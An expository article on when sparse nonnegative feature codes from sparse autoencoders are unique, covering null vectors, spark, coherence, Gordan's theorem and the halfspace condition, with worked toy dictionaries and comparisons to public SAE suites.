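# Nonnegativity constraints and the uniqueness of sparse feature codes

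## Reading active features from a model's activation

Language models compute with long vectors of numbers, which interpretability researchers try to explain in terms people can understand. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, which writes a vector as a weighted sum of a few "feature" directions, with no negative weights. These directions come from a dictionary that contains many more of them than the vector has entries, so many different sets of weights produce the same vector, and at most one of them matches what the model represented. Requiring nearly all the weights to be zero and none to be negative narrows the choice. Researchers in signal processing and convex geometry have worked out when a sparse nonnegative solution is the only one, and their theorems are relevant to sparse autoencoders, whose weights are also sparse and nonnegative.

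### Features as directions

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carry one vector of d numbers per token from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the running total, called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of d numbers at a chosen point inside the model, most often the residual stream after a given layer. Some autoencoders work on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, the two parts of a layer, but the residual stream is the only site covered by all the public collections compared in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

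A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its strength. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested the additive part of this hypothesis on a vision model. They generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together, and ran all three through the network. The vectors for the elephant and the ball summed to roughly the vector for the combined picture. The same pattern held for photographs of a dog and a cat, and ten further examples supported it for the network's vectors but not for raw pixels. The test was small and used only images.

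A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, and there are presumably far more than a few thousand properties worth representing. A network can represent more than d features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which does little damage as long as few features are present at once. This is called superposition. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) express the hypothesis as three conditions in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*: there are many more directions than dimensions, any one activation uses only a few of them, and no two directions are close to parallel. They measure the third by coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length directions, which must stay below some small number.

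### One activation, many codes

Put the m feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix, and the result is the dictionary D, with d rows and m columns. A code z is a list of m weights, one per feature, and the activation y is then

y = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The support of a code is the set of features with nonzero weight. A code is k-sparse if its support has at most k features.

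Two dimensions and three directions are enough to show the difficulty. Take d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the activation is (3, 4). The code (3, 4, 0) reproduces it. So does (0, 0, 5), since five times d₃ is also (3, 4). There are infinitely many others, because 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ − d₃ = 0. The vector v = (0.6, 0.8, −1) therefore satisfies Dv = 0, which makes it a null vector: adding any multiple of it to a code leaves the activation unchanged. Every code for (3, 4) has the form

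(3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t)

for some number t. If weights may have either sign, t can be anything. If they must be nonnegative, t has to lie between 0 and 5. The sign constraint has cut an infinite line down to a segment, but the segment still holds infinitely many codes. Sparsity picks out one end of it, the code (0, 0, 5).

No single direction can produce the activation (3, 1), but three different codes produce it using two directions each: (3, 1, 0), (2.25, 0, 1.25) and (0, −3, 5). Nonnegativity rules out (0, −3, 5). The other two are equally sparse, and the activation alone gives no way to choose between them.

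The cone generated by a set of directions is the set of all vectors that nonnegative weights on those directions can produce. The three directions of the example generate the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are at least zero. An activation such as (−1, 2) falls outside this cone, so it has no nonnegative code, though it has many signed ones. Each pair of directions also generates a cone, and (3, 1) has more than one nonnegative code because it lies both in the cone of d₁ and d₂ and in the cone of d₁ and d₃.

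The algebra is the same in higher dimensions. Any two codes for one activation differ by a null vector of the dictionary, and a dictionary with m columns and d rows has at least m − d independent null vectors.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces its code

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The decoder holds the dictionary and turns a code back into an activation. The encoder goes the other way, from activation to code, in one cheap step. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic design as

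z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Dz + b,

where x is the raw activation, x̂ the reconstruction, W the encoder's matrix and c its bias. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector b, the decoder bias, is a fixed baseline that is the same for every input. The encoder subtracts it before doing anything else and the decoder adds it back at the end, so the code only has to explain how the activation differs from the baseline. In the equation y = Dz, then, y stands for x − b.

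The need to subtract the decoder bias is easy to miss in released weights. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) subtract the decoder bias b from the activation x during training, then fold the subtraction into the encoder's bias c, since W(x − b) + c equals Wx + (c − Wb). The finished encoder takes the raw activation, but anyone who uses another method to read features with the same dictionary still has to subtract b first.

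The weights are nonnegative because of the encoder's last operation. ReLU does this by setting negative values to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders. JumpReLU gives each feature a positive threshold, sets anything below the threshold to zero and passes larger values through unchanged. The threshold is meant to block the raw scores slightly above zero that the encoder often gives to absent features. A plain ReLU lets these scores through, and lowering the bias to block them also shrinks the weights of features that are present.

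TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This does not guarantee nonnegative weights, because an input with fewer than k positive scores would keep some negative ones. Gao and colleagues therefore also apply a ReLU in their code, though they note that training looks the same with or without it because the k largest scores are almost always positive. The encoder of *Llama Scope* (2024) also applies ReLU and then TopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant called BatchTopK, which also starts with a ReLU but pools the scores from a batch of B activations and keeps the kB largest overall. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooled selection, which in effect turns the encoder into a JumpReLU with one threshold for all features.

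Nonnegative weights also fit the idea that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Murphy and coauthors replaced ordinary word vectors with sparse nonnegative ones, and precision on a test of human interpretability rose from 46% to 92%. Because the vectors differed in both sparsity and sign, we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from nonnegativity.

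The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a public suite with a separate autoencoder for every layer of seven models. All the autoencoders use TopK with ReLU on the residual stream.

| Models in Qwen-Scope | Dimensions d | Features m | Expansion factor m/d | Active features k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32K | 16 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 64K | 16 | 50 or 100 |
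| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 80K | 16 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K | 16 | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (wide) | 2,048 | 128K | 64 | 100 |

In the 4,096-dimensional case, the dictionary has 65,536 directions, so it has at least 61,440 independent null vectors, compared with one in the toy example. A code with 50 active features uses fewer than one in a thousand of the dictionary's directions.

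The suite from McDougall and colleagues, built on Google's Gemma 3 models, covers a wider range, with 16 thousand to 1 million features and a target average of 10 to 150 active features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the public model cards give ranges of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 for the small, medium and big settings. The difference between an average and a maximum matters for any theorem about k-sparse codes, because a TopK encoder never exceeds its k, whereas a JumpReLU encoder that averages 50 active features will go well past 50 on some tokens.

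None of these autoencoders reconstructs its activations exactly, so y is only close to Dz. When Gao and colleagues inserted the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, the model's predictions worsened to the level they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the compute. It still makes sense to start with the exact equation, because a code that is ambiguous when reconstruction is exact is at least as ambiguous when there is error.

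### Decoding with the dictionary in hand

A sparse autoencoder can have the wrong directions, or it can put the wrong weights on the right ones. Classical sparse coding, as Mencattini and colleagues describe it, searches for both a dictionary of directions and a code of weights for each activation, balancing reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. This requires a separate optimization for every activation. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a shared encoder to predict the codes, which may be worse than those the optimization would have found. This shortfall is called the amortization gap.

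After training, the dictionary D is fixed, and the narrower question of which code is right for a new activation remains. A uniqueness theorem can answer that question, but it cannot show that the model uses the directions in D. The encoder gives one candidate code, though it is limited to what a single matrix and a ReLU can compute. Per-input decoding gives other candidates by solving an optimization problem for each activation. Three such problems matter most.

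A **sparsest code** has the fewest nonzero weights among all codes z with Dz = y. If requiring exact reproduction is too strict, there are three ways to relax it: cap the error and minimize the number of active features, cap the number of active features and minimize the error, or minimize the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. The last two are also used in training. A TopK autoencoder minimizes squared error with at most k active features, and the JumpReLU loss of Rajamanoharan and colleagues is squared error plus λ times the number of active features. Both training methods average over many activations and are limited to codes that the encoder can produce.

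**Minimum-sum decoding** chooses the nonnegative code with Dz = y whose weights have the smallest sum. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently even at large sizes. In the toy example, it decodes the activation (3, 4) as (0, 0, 5), the sparsest code, because its weights sum to 5 and those of (3, 4, 0) sum to 7. It decodes (3, 1) as (2.25, 0, 1.25), whose sum is 3.5, rather than (3, 1, 0), whose sum is 4. That answer would be wrong if the model had combined d₁ and d₂.

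The sum of the weights in a nonnegative code equals its L1 norm, which the original ReLU autoencoders used as a penalty. This sum is a meaningful measure only if all the directions have the same length, since doubling a direction's length halves the weight it needs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that training would otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions to match. Most designs prevent this by fixing every direction at length one.

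**Nonnegative least squares** finds the nonnegative code with the smallest squared reconstruction error, with no reward for sparsity. For (−1, 2), which lies outside the cone, the closest point in the cone is (0, 2), so the code is (0, 2, 0). For (3, 4), every code on the segment has zero error, so the method does not distinguish between them. When the method does return a sparse code, the sparsity comes only from the sign constraint and the geometry of the dictionary.

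People usually want the sparsest code, which is also the hardest to compute. With 65,536 features and 50 of them active, there are about 10¹⁷⁶ possible supports, far too many to try them all. No fast method is known for the general problem either. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every instance would yield a fast method for every problem in the class NP. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) proved in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* that it stays NP-hard when the weights have to be nonnegative. For the penalized version, their proof covers values of λ between 0 and 3.

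The argument starts from the problem of deciding, given d items and a list of triplets of those items, whether one can pick triplets so that every item falls in exactly one of them. This problem is known to be hard. Let each item be a coordinate, let y be the vector of all ones, and turn each triplet into a direction with ones for its three items and zeros elsewhere. Each direction has only three nonzero coordinates, so any code for y needs at least d/3 active features. A code can have exactly d/3 only if its triplets don't overlap, in which case every active weight is one. Finding the sparsest code therefore solves the original problem. The weights in that solution are all zeros and ones, so finding the sparsest code is just as hard when negative weights are forbidden.

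Nguyen and colleagues also sketch a second proof, which better shows what the sign constraint can do. They append the opposite of every direction to any dictionary D, giving [D, −D]. A weight of −2 on a direction becomes a weight of +2 on its opposite, and the number of active features stays the same. Every signed problem is therefore a nonnegative problem with a doubled dictionary, so a fast nonnegative decoder that worked for all dictionaries would also handle signed codes. The doubled dictionary consists entirely of antipodal pairs, which is one reason to look for such pairs in trained autoencoders.

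NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, and the problem may be much easier for a particular dictionary. In the toy example, whether the nonnegative code is unique depends on where the directions point. The activation (3, 0) has infinitely many signed codes, all of the form (3 − 0.6t, −0.8t, t). Any nonzero t makes one of the last two weights negative, so the nonnegativity constraint leaves only (3, 0, 0), without any help from sparsity. If d₃ is reversed to (−0.6, −0.8), the null vector becomes (0.6, 0.8, 1). Adding any positive multiple of this vector to (3, 0, 0) gives another nonnegative code, so there are infinitely many. What does the constraint add for a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions in a few thousand dimensions?

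## Three senses in which a nonnegative code can be unique

Whether a code is unique depends on which other codes count as alternatives. In the toy example, the denser nonnegative codes for (3, 4) count as alternatives in nonnegative least squares but not in a search for the sparsest code.

This gives three properties that a dictionary D can have at a given sparsity k. Each is a guarantee about every k-sparse code.

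- **Property A:** no two different k-sparse codes give the same activation, whatever the signs of their weights.
- **Property B:** no two different nonnegative k-sparse codes give the same activation.
- **Property C:** if a nonnegative k-sparse code gives an activation, no other nonnegative code gives it, however many features the other code uses.

Property A does not use the sign constraint, so it is the baseline for measuring what the constraint adds. Property B requires both codes to be nonnegative. Property C does too, but allows the alternative code to be dense. When C holds, the sparse code is the only nonnegative code with zero error, so any method that finds such a code has found the sparse one.

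### Testing a dictionary by its null vectors

Two codes for the same activation differ by a null vector, so each property amounts to a condition on the dictionary's null vectors.

Property A holds exactly when every null vector has more than 2k nonzero entries. If two different k-sparse codes give the same activation, their difference is a null vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Conversely, if a null vector v has at most 2k nonzero entries, we can split them between two codes p and q, with at most k in each, and reverse the signs of those in q. Then v = p − q, so Dp = Dq, and p and q are different k-sparse codes for the same activation. The theorem is due to Donoho and Elad, and PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution* gives this proof. The smallest number of nonzero entries in any null vector is called the spark of the dictionary, so property A means that the spark is greater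 than 2k.

Property B holds exactly when no nonzero null vector has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. If z and z′ are different nonnegative k-sparse codes for the same activation, then z − z′ is a nonzero null vector. It can be positive only where z is positive and negative only where z′ is positive, so it has at most k entries of each sign. For the converse, let v be a nonzero null vector. Then v = v⁺ − v⁻, where v⁺ keeps the positive entries of v, v⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries, and both are zero elsewhere. Since v is null, v⁺ and v⁻ are different nonnegative codes for the same activation. If v has at most k entries of each sign, both codes are k-sparse and B fails.

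Property C holds exactly when every null vector has more than k negative entries. Let z be a nonnegative k-sparse code and z′ any other nonnegative code for the same activation. The difference z′ − z is a null vector, and it can be negative only where z is positive, so it has at most k negative entries. Conversely, if a null vector v has at most k negative entries, then v⁻ is a nonnegative k-sparse code and v⁺ is another nonnegative code for the same activation. Since −v is a null vector whenever v is, every null vector must also have more than k positive entries for property C to hold. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) state the test in this two-sided form in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*.

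Let p and n be the numbers of positive and negative entries in a null vector. The three tests then follow one pattern.

| Property | Condition on every null vector |
|---|---|
| C | the smaller of p and n is greater than k |
| A | the average of p and n is greater than k |
| B | the larger of p and n is greater than k |

The smaller of two numbers is never above their average, and the average is never above the larger. So C implies A, and A implies B.

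It may seem odd that C, which is only about nonnegative codes, rules out a second signed code. The reason is that a negative weight on one side of an equation is a positive weight on the other. Suppose z and z′ are signed k-sparse codes with Dz = Dz′. Moving the negative weights across gives

D(z⁺ + z′⁻) = D(z′⁺ + z⁻).

The codes on both sides are now nonnegative and have at most 2k nonzero entries in total, so at least one of them is k-sparse. By property C the two codes are equal, so z = z′.

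### Four directions in three dimensions

A small dictionary shows that the properties are not equivalent. Its directions are the coordinate axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, plus the diagonal (1, 1, 1)/√3. The three axes sum to √3 times the diagonal, so every nonzero null vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, −√3) and has three entries of one sign and one of the other.

Both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, √3) are 2-sparse codes for the activation (1, 1, 0). The second subtracts the third axis from √3 times the diagonal. Property A therefore fails at k = 2, and sparsity gives no reason to prefer either code if negative weights are allowed. Only the first code is nonnegative. Property B holds at k = 2 because the larger of 3 and 1 is greater than 2, so no activation from this dictionary has two different nonnegative 2-sparse codes.

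The activation (1, 1, 1) shows why property C fails. Its sparsest nonnegative code is (0, 0, 0, √3), with only the diagonal feature active, and by property B no other nonnegative code has one or two active features. But (1, 1, 1, 0) is also nonnegative and fits equally well, as does every mixture of the two codes.

C can fail for a dictionary even though many individual codes are the only nonnegative ones for their activations. For example, all codes for (1, 1, 0) have the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t, −√3t). The third entry is negative when t is negative and the fourth is negative when t is positive, so t must be 0 for the code to be nonnegative. *Sparse Recovery of Positive Signals with Minimal Expansion* (Khajehnejad, Dimakis and colleagues, 2009) gives a test for one support at a time: nonnegative codes on a support S are the only nonnegative codes for their activations exactly when no nonzero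 null vector has all its negative entries inside S. The paper states the test for matrices with nonnegative entries, but the proof also works without that assumption. In this example, the support {1, 2} passes the test and the support {4} fails it.

The smallest dictionary that satisfies B but neither A nor C is D = [1, −1], which has two opposite directions on a line. The activation 2 has the signed 1-sparse codes (2, 0) and (0, −2), so A fails at k = 1. Only (2, 0) is nonnegative, and every other nonzero activation also has exactly one nonnegative 1-sparse code, so B holds. But (3, 1) and (100, 98) are also nonnegative codes for 2, so C fails.

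Each dictionary in the following table has a single null vector, up to scaling. The last three columns show the largest k at which each property holds. A zero means that the property holds only for the code with no active features, and a dash means that it fails even for that code.

| Directions | Signs in the null vector | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
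| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−0.6, −0.8) | 3 and 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| e₁, e₂, e₃, (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 2 and 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sign constraint produces the largest gain of B over A when the null vector is lopsided. The directions in the last row point to the corners of a square, and their null vector is balanced because the square's diagonals cross at its centre. In that case the three properties coincide.

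A dash appears when some null vector has no negative entries. By Gordan's theorem, a dictionary has no such null vector exactly when some vector has a strictly positive inner product with every direction, which is the halfspace condition. Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein (2008) showed in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* that under this condition a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code is the only nonnegative one. The sparsity bound depends on coherence.

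### What property B does and does not settle

When property B holds and a nonnegative k-sparse code fits, every other nonnegative code has more than k active features, so the code is the sparsest nonnegative one. A signed code may still be sparser. Qin, Xiu and colleagues (2012), in *Linear Program Relaxation of Sparse Nonnegative Recovery in Compressive Sensing Microarrays*, give an example with the directions (1, −1), (1, 0) and (−3, 2). For the activation (3, −2), the sparsest nonnegative code is (2, 1, 0), which has two active features, while the sparsest signed code is (0, 0, −1), which has one. The null vector is (2, 1, 1), which has no negative entries, so B holds at k = 2 and A does not. Zhao (2012), in *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions*, warns for this reason that results about sparsest codes do not carry over directly to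 sparsest nonnegative codes.

If B fails, several nonnegative codes may tie for sparsest. Qin and colleagues proved that such codes always have different supports, so they differ in which features are active. If two of them had the same support, their difference would be a null vector on that support. Adding a suitable multiple of it to one of the codes would bring some weight down to zero while keeping the others nonnegative, which would produce a sparser nonnegative code and contradict the assumption that the two were sparsest. In the toy dictionary, for example, the activation (3, 1) has the tied codes (3, 1, 0) and (2.25, 0, 1.25), which use different features. This is the more serious kind of ambiguity for interpretability, because the two codes give different explanations of the input.

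Qin and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for a code with k active features to be the unique sparsest nonnegative code. It uses two numbers. The first, δ, bounds how far the squared length of Dx can differ from the squared length of x, as a fraction, when x is nonnegative and k-sparse. The second, θ, bounds the absolute inner product of Dx and Dy when x and y are nonnegative, k-sparse, of length one and on disjoint supports. The code is unique if δ + θ is less than 1. To see why, take a null vector v with at most k entries of each sign. Then Dv⁺ − Dv⁻ is zero, but its squared length is at least

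(1 − δ − θ)(‖v⁺‖² + ‖v⁻‖²),

which is positive.

This condition fails for the opposite pair D = [1, −1], where δ = 0 and θ = 1, even though B holds there at k = 1. It fails because θ is defined with an absolute value. The uniqueness proof only needs the inner product of Dv⁺ and Dv⁻ not to be too large, and for the opposite pair it is negative, so removing the absolute value would make the condition cover this case.

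### How hard it is to check property A

Finding the spark of a large dictionary is difficult, so in practice people use lower bounds on it. The best known comes from coherence. Zhao (2012), in *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions*, states it as

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ,

where μ is the coherence. For unit-length directions the proof is short. Take a null vector v with s nonzero entries and let vᵢ be the one with the largest absolute value. The inner product of Dv with dᵢ is zero, so vᵢ must cancel the contributions of the other s − 1 directions. Each of those is at most μ|vᵢ| in size. Hence (s − 1)μ is at least 1, which gives the bound. It guarantees property A whenever k is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2.

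Coherence is easy to compute, but the guarantee it gives is weak. With μ = 0.1, it covers codes with up to 5 active features. Better training cannot raise this limit very far, because many directions in a limited number of dimensions cannot all be nearly perpendicular. By the Welch bound, μ² is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) for m unit-length directions in d dimensions. With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, as in the Qwen-Scope autoencoders for the 8B and 9B models, μ is at least 0.015. The coherence guarantee therefore covers at most 33 active features for even an ideal dictionary of that size, while those autoencoders use 50 or 100.

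Property A holds far more widely than we can prove using coherence. A dictionary is generic if any d of its directions are linearly independent, which is true of randomly drawn directions with probability one. Every nonzero null vector of a generic dictionary has at least d + 1 nonzero entries, so property A holds whenever 2k is at most d. In 4,096 dimensions, this allows k up to 2,048, however many features the dictionary has. Exact uniqueness among signed sparse codes is therefore easy to satisfy at the sizes people train, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find the code or rule out a second code that fits almost as well.

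### The constraint does not save dimensions

Property B is weaker than property A, so it may hold in fewer dimensions. For any given dictionary, however, the possible gain in k is limited. If A fails at k, some null vector has at most 2k nonzero entries, and hence at most 2k of each sign, so B fails at 2k. If k is the smallest value at which A fails, the sign constraint can therefore raise the guaranteed number of active features to at most 2k − 1. The opposite pair reaches this limit, since A fails at 1 and B holds at 1.

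When the dictionary has more directions than dimensions, Property A requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least 2k, because any d + 1 directions are linearly dependent. Property B requires the same if the dictionary has at least 2k + 1 directions.

To prove it, suppose that there are at least 2k + 1 directions but that d is at most 2k − 1. Choose any 2k + 1 of the directions. Their null vectors form a space of at least two dimensions, so a nonzero null vector v can be changed continuously into −v through nonzero null vectors. If B held, each vector along this path would have more than k positive entries or more than k negative entries, but not both, since it has only 2k + 1 entries. Because v and −v have opposite majorities, the majority would have to switch somewhere along the path. But a small enough change keeps positive entries positive and negative entries negative, so each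 vector has the same majority as its near neighbours, and no switch can occur. Some nonzero null vector must therefore have at most k entries of each sign, and B fails.

The argument needs the (2k + 1)th direction. The four-direction dictionary satisfies B at k = 2 in only three dimensions, but it has just 2k directions. Its null vectors all lie on one line, so v cannot be turned into −v without passing through zero. Adding a fifth direction through (1, 2, 3) makes B fail at k = 2, because the activation (2, 2, 3) then equals both (1, 2, 3) + e₁ and 2(1, 1, 1) + e₃, which are two nonnegative codes with two active features each. Any other fifth direction would also make B fail.

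All five directions in this case have positive coordinate sums, so each can be scaled to end on the plane where the coordinates add up to one. The axes become the corners of a triangle, and the other two directions become points inside it. A nonnegative combination of two directions corresponds to a point on the segment between them. The segment from the fifth point to e₁ crosses the segment from the centre to e₃, and the crossing point is the ambiguous activation, scaled by 1/7. Any five points in a plane must produce a crossing of this kind. *Invariants of graph drawings in the plane* (2018) proves more generally that if each pair of five points is joined by a curve in the plane, two curves with no endpoint in common must meet.

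The higher-dimensional version is the van Kampen–Flores theorem from the 1930s. In the form needed here, any 2k + 1 points in 2k − 2 dimensions include two disjoint sets of k points whose convex hulls (the sets of all weighted averages of their points) meet. *Linear embeddings of random complexes* (2022) states a slightly more general result that also covers odd dimensions. If a dictionary's directions satisfy the halfspace condition, the scaling trick turns 2k + 1 directions in 2k − 1 dimensions into 2k + 1 points in 2k − 2 dimensions. A point shared by the two hulls is then an activation with two nonnegative k-sparse codes. The survey *Tverberg's theorem is 50 years old* (2017) gives the topological version, which allows curved pieces instead of straight ones. The argument by rotating null vectors is more elementary and does not need the halfspace condition.

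These results show that, for a generic dictionary with at least d + 3 directions, properties A and B both hold exactly when k is at most d/2. A sparse autoencoder with an expansion factor of 16 has far more than d + 3 features, so unless its directions have exact dependencies among them, the sign constraint does not increase the number of active features for which every sparse code is unique. This conclusion concerns the worst code, so the constraint may still help with most codes or make the right one easier to find.

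Property C needs one more dimension than property A. Every null vector must have at least k + 1 entries of each sign, so at least 2k + 2 nonzero entries, while some null vector has at most d + 1. So d must be at least 2k + 1, as Wang and colleagues proved by another route. The corners of the square achieve this minimum for k = 1, and special arrangements such as cyclic polytopes do so for larger k. The extra dimension hardly matters in practice. The more important difference is that almost every dictionary with d = 2k has property A, whereas property C at d = 2k + 1 requires a special arrangement of directions.

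### A theory of features that does not need the sign

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, rest a theory of language model representations on this kind of uniqueness. They postulate a fixed set of M "atomic" directions such that every representation is a combination of at most K of them with nonnegative weights. The codes are nonnegative by definition, but their uniqueness comes from a separate condition on the directions, a lower restricted isometry property. For some fixed γ > 0, it requires

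‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries, whatever their signs. If two K-sparse codes gave the same representation, their difference v would have at most 2K nonzero entries and Dv would be zero, so v would be zero too. This is property A with a margin. Property A requires Dv to be nonzero for all such v, and γ sets how far from zero it has to be. The argument works just as well for signed codes.

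Peng and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique. If the inputs use every set of K atoms in sufficiently varied proportions, then any other dictionary that has the same size and sparsity, satisfies the same condition, and reproduces the representations exactly must have the same directions, apart from their order. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some input. Peng and colleagues use nonnegativity in one step of the proof that the two dictionaries match. After showing that each direction in one dictionary lies on the same line as a direction in the other, they use the sign constraint to conclude that the two point the same way.

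They tested the theory's predictions by training autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. These results are evidence that training repeatedly finds some of the same directions. They bear less directly on whether a given dictionary allows only one sparse code per activation, because the tests compared dictionaries rather than alternative codes.

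Ignoring the sign does not increase the number of dimensions the theory requires, because for large generic dictionaries property B would require just as many. It does restrict which dictionaries qualify. Two exactly opposite directions cancel when their weights are equal, so no positive γ is possible. For two unit-length directions, γ can be at most 0.32 whether their inner product is −0.9 or +0.9, so the condition restricts near-opposites as much as near-duplicates. But when weights are nonnegative and only one of the two features is active, near-duplicates produce almost the same activation, while near-opposites produce activations that point in almost opposite directions.

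## The halfspace condition and when nonnegativity alone fixes the code

Property C can hold only under the halfspace condition: some vector w must satisfy

⟨w, dⱼ⟩ > 0 for j = 1, …, m,

which means that all the directions lie strictly on one side of the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w.

Papers on signal processing usually state the condition in terms of the rows of D. Multiplying each row by the matching entry of w and adding the results gives a vector of m numbers whose jth entry is ⟨w, dⱼ⟩. The condition therefore holds exactly when some weighted sum of the rows, with weights of either sign, has only positive entries. In the papers' wording, the row span of D (the set of all weighted sums of its rows) meets the positive orthant (the set of vectors with only positive entries).

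The toy dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) satisfies the condition with w = (1, 1), which gives inner products of 1, 1 and 1.4. If d₃ is reversed to (−0.6, −0.8), no w satisfies it, because the first two directions require both entries of w to be positive, which makes the inner product with the third negative.

### Gordan's theorem

Gordan's theorem says that exactly one of the following is true of any dictionary:

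- some w has a strictly positive inner product with every direction;
- some nonzero, nonnegative v satisfies Dv = 0.

They cannot both be true. If they were, the inner product of w with Dv would be zero, because Dv is zero. But it would also be positive, because it equals the sum of the terms ⟨w, dⱼ⟩vⱼ, none of which is negative and at least one of which is positive.

One of them must be true because the convex hull of the directions either contains the origin or does not. If it does, some weighted average of the directions is zero, and its weights form a nonnegative null vector. If it does not, let w be the point of the hull closest to the origin. The segment from w to any direction dⱼ stays inside the hull, so no point on it is closer to the origin than w. This requires ⟨w, dⱼ − w⟩ ≥ 0, so ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ ≥ ‖w‖² > 0. Wang and colleagues prove the same equivalence using a hyperplane that separates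 the hull from the origin.

When the condition fails, no activation has a unique nonnegative code. Let v be a nonzero nonnegative null vector and z any nonnegative code. Then for every positive t, z + tv is also a nonnegative code for the same activation, however sparse z is. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the weights in these codes can be too. If every entry of v is positive, the sign constraint does not restrict which activations have a code, because adding a large enough multiple of v makes any signed code nonnegative.

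The ambiguity may affect only some of the features. With the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), every nonnegative code for (3, 4) has the form (t, t, 5) with t ≥ 0. The third weight is fixed, but the first two features can have any equal nonnegative weights because their directions cancel.

Unlike the spark, the halfspace condition is easy to check. We can solve a linear program to find a w whose inner product with every direction is at least 1. This is equivalent to requiring positive inner products, because w can be scaled up. If there is no such w, a second linear program will find a nonnegative null vector.

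### A weighted sum shared by every code

Suppose the condition holds, and write cⱼ for ⟨w, dⱼ⟩. Taking the inner product of w with both sides of y = Dz gives

c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + cₘzₘ = ⟨w, y⟩.

The right-hand side depends only on the activation, so every code for y has the same weighted sum. In the toy example, the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both give 7, since 1.4 × 5 = 7. The equation holds for signed codes too, but in a nonnegative code no weight zⱼ can exceed ⟨w, y⟩/cⱼ, because the other terms cannot be negative.

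We can divide each direction dⱼ by its cⱼ and multiply its weight by the same number. The rescaled directions uⱼ = dⱼ/cⱼ form a dictionary U, and the new weights xⱼ = cⱼzⱼ reproduce the same activation with the same features active. With U, the weights of every code for y add up to ⟨w, y⟩, so all nonnegative codes tie under minimum-sum decoding. If we can show that minimum-sum decoding has only one solution for U, that solution must be the only nonnegative code.

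Khajehnejad and colleagues study matrices with nonnegative entries and equal column sums. These matrices need no rescaling, because taking w to be the vector of all ones makes the cⱼ equal, which fixes the plain sum of the weights.

Rescaling helps with proofs but does not improve the decoder. In the toy example, minimum-sum decoding no longer favors the sparser code (0, 0, 5) after rescaling.

### The Bruckstein–Elad–Zibulevsky theorem

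Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations*, turned this observation into a bound on sparsity. The rescaled directions generally have different lengths, so the bound uses a version of coherence that takes length into account. The one-sided coherence σ is the largest value of

|⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩| / ‖uᵢ‖²

over all ordered pairs of different directions. Ordinary coherence divides by the product of the two lengths. One-sided coherence divides by the square of one length, and the maximum includes the case where that direction is the shorter of the two. It is therefore never smaller than ordinary coherence, and the two are equal when all the lengths are equal.

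The theorem, as Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2013), in *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations*, restate it, says that if D satisfies the halfspace condition and a nonnegative code for y has k active features, with

k < (1 + 1/σ)/2,

then y has no other nonnegative code.

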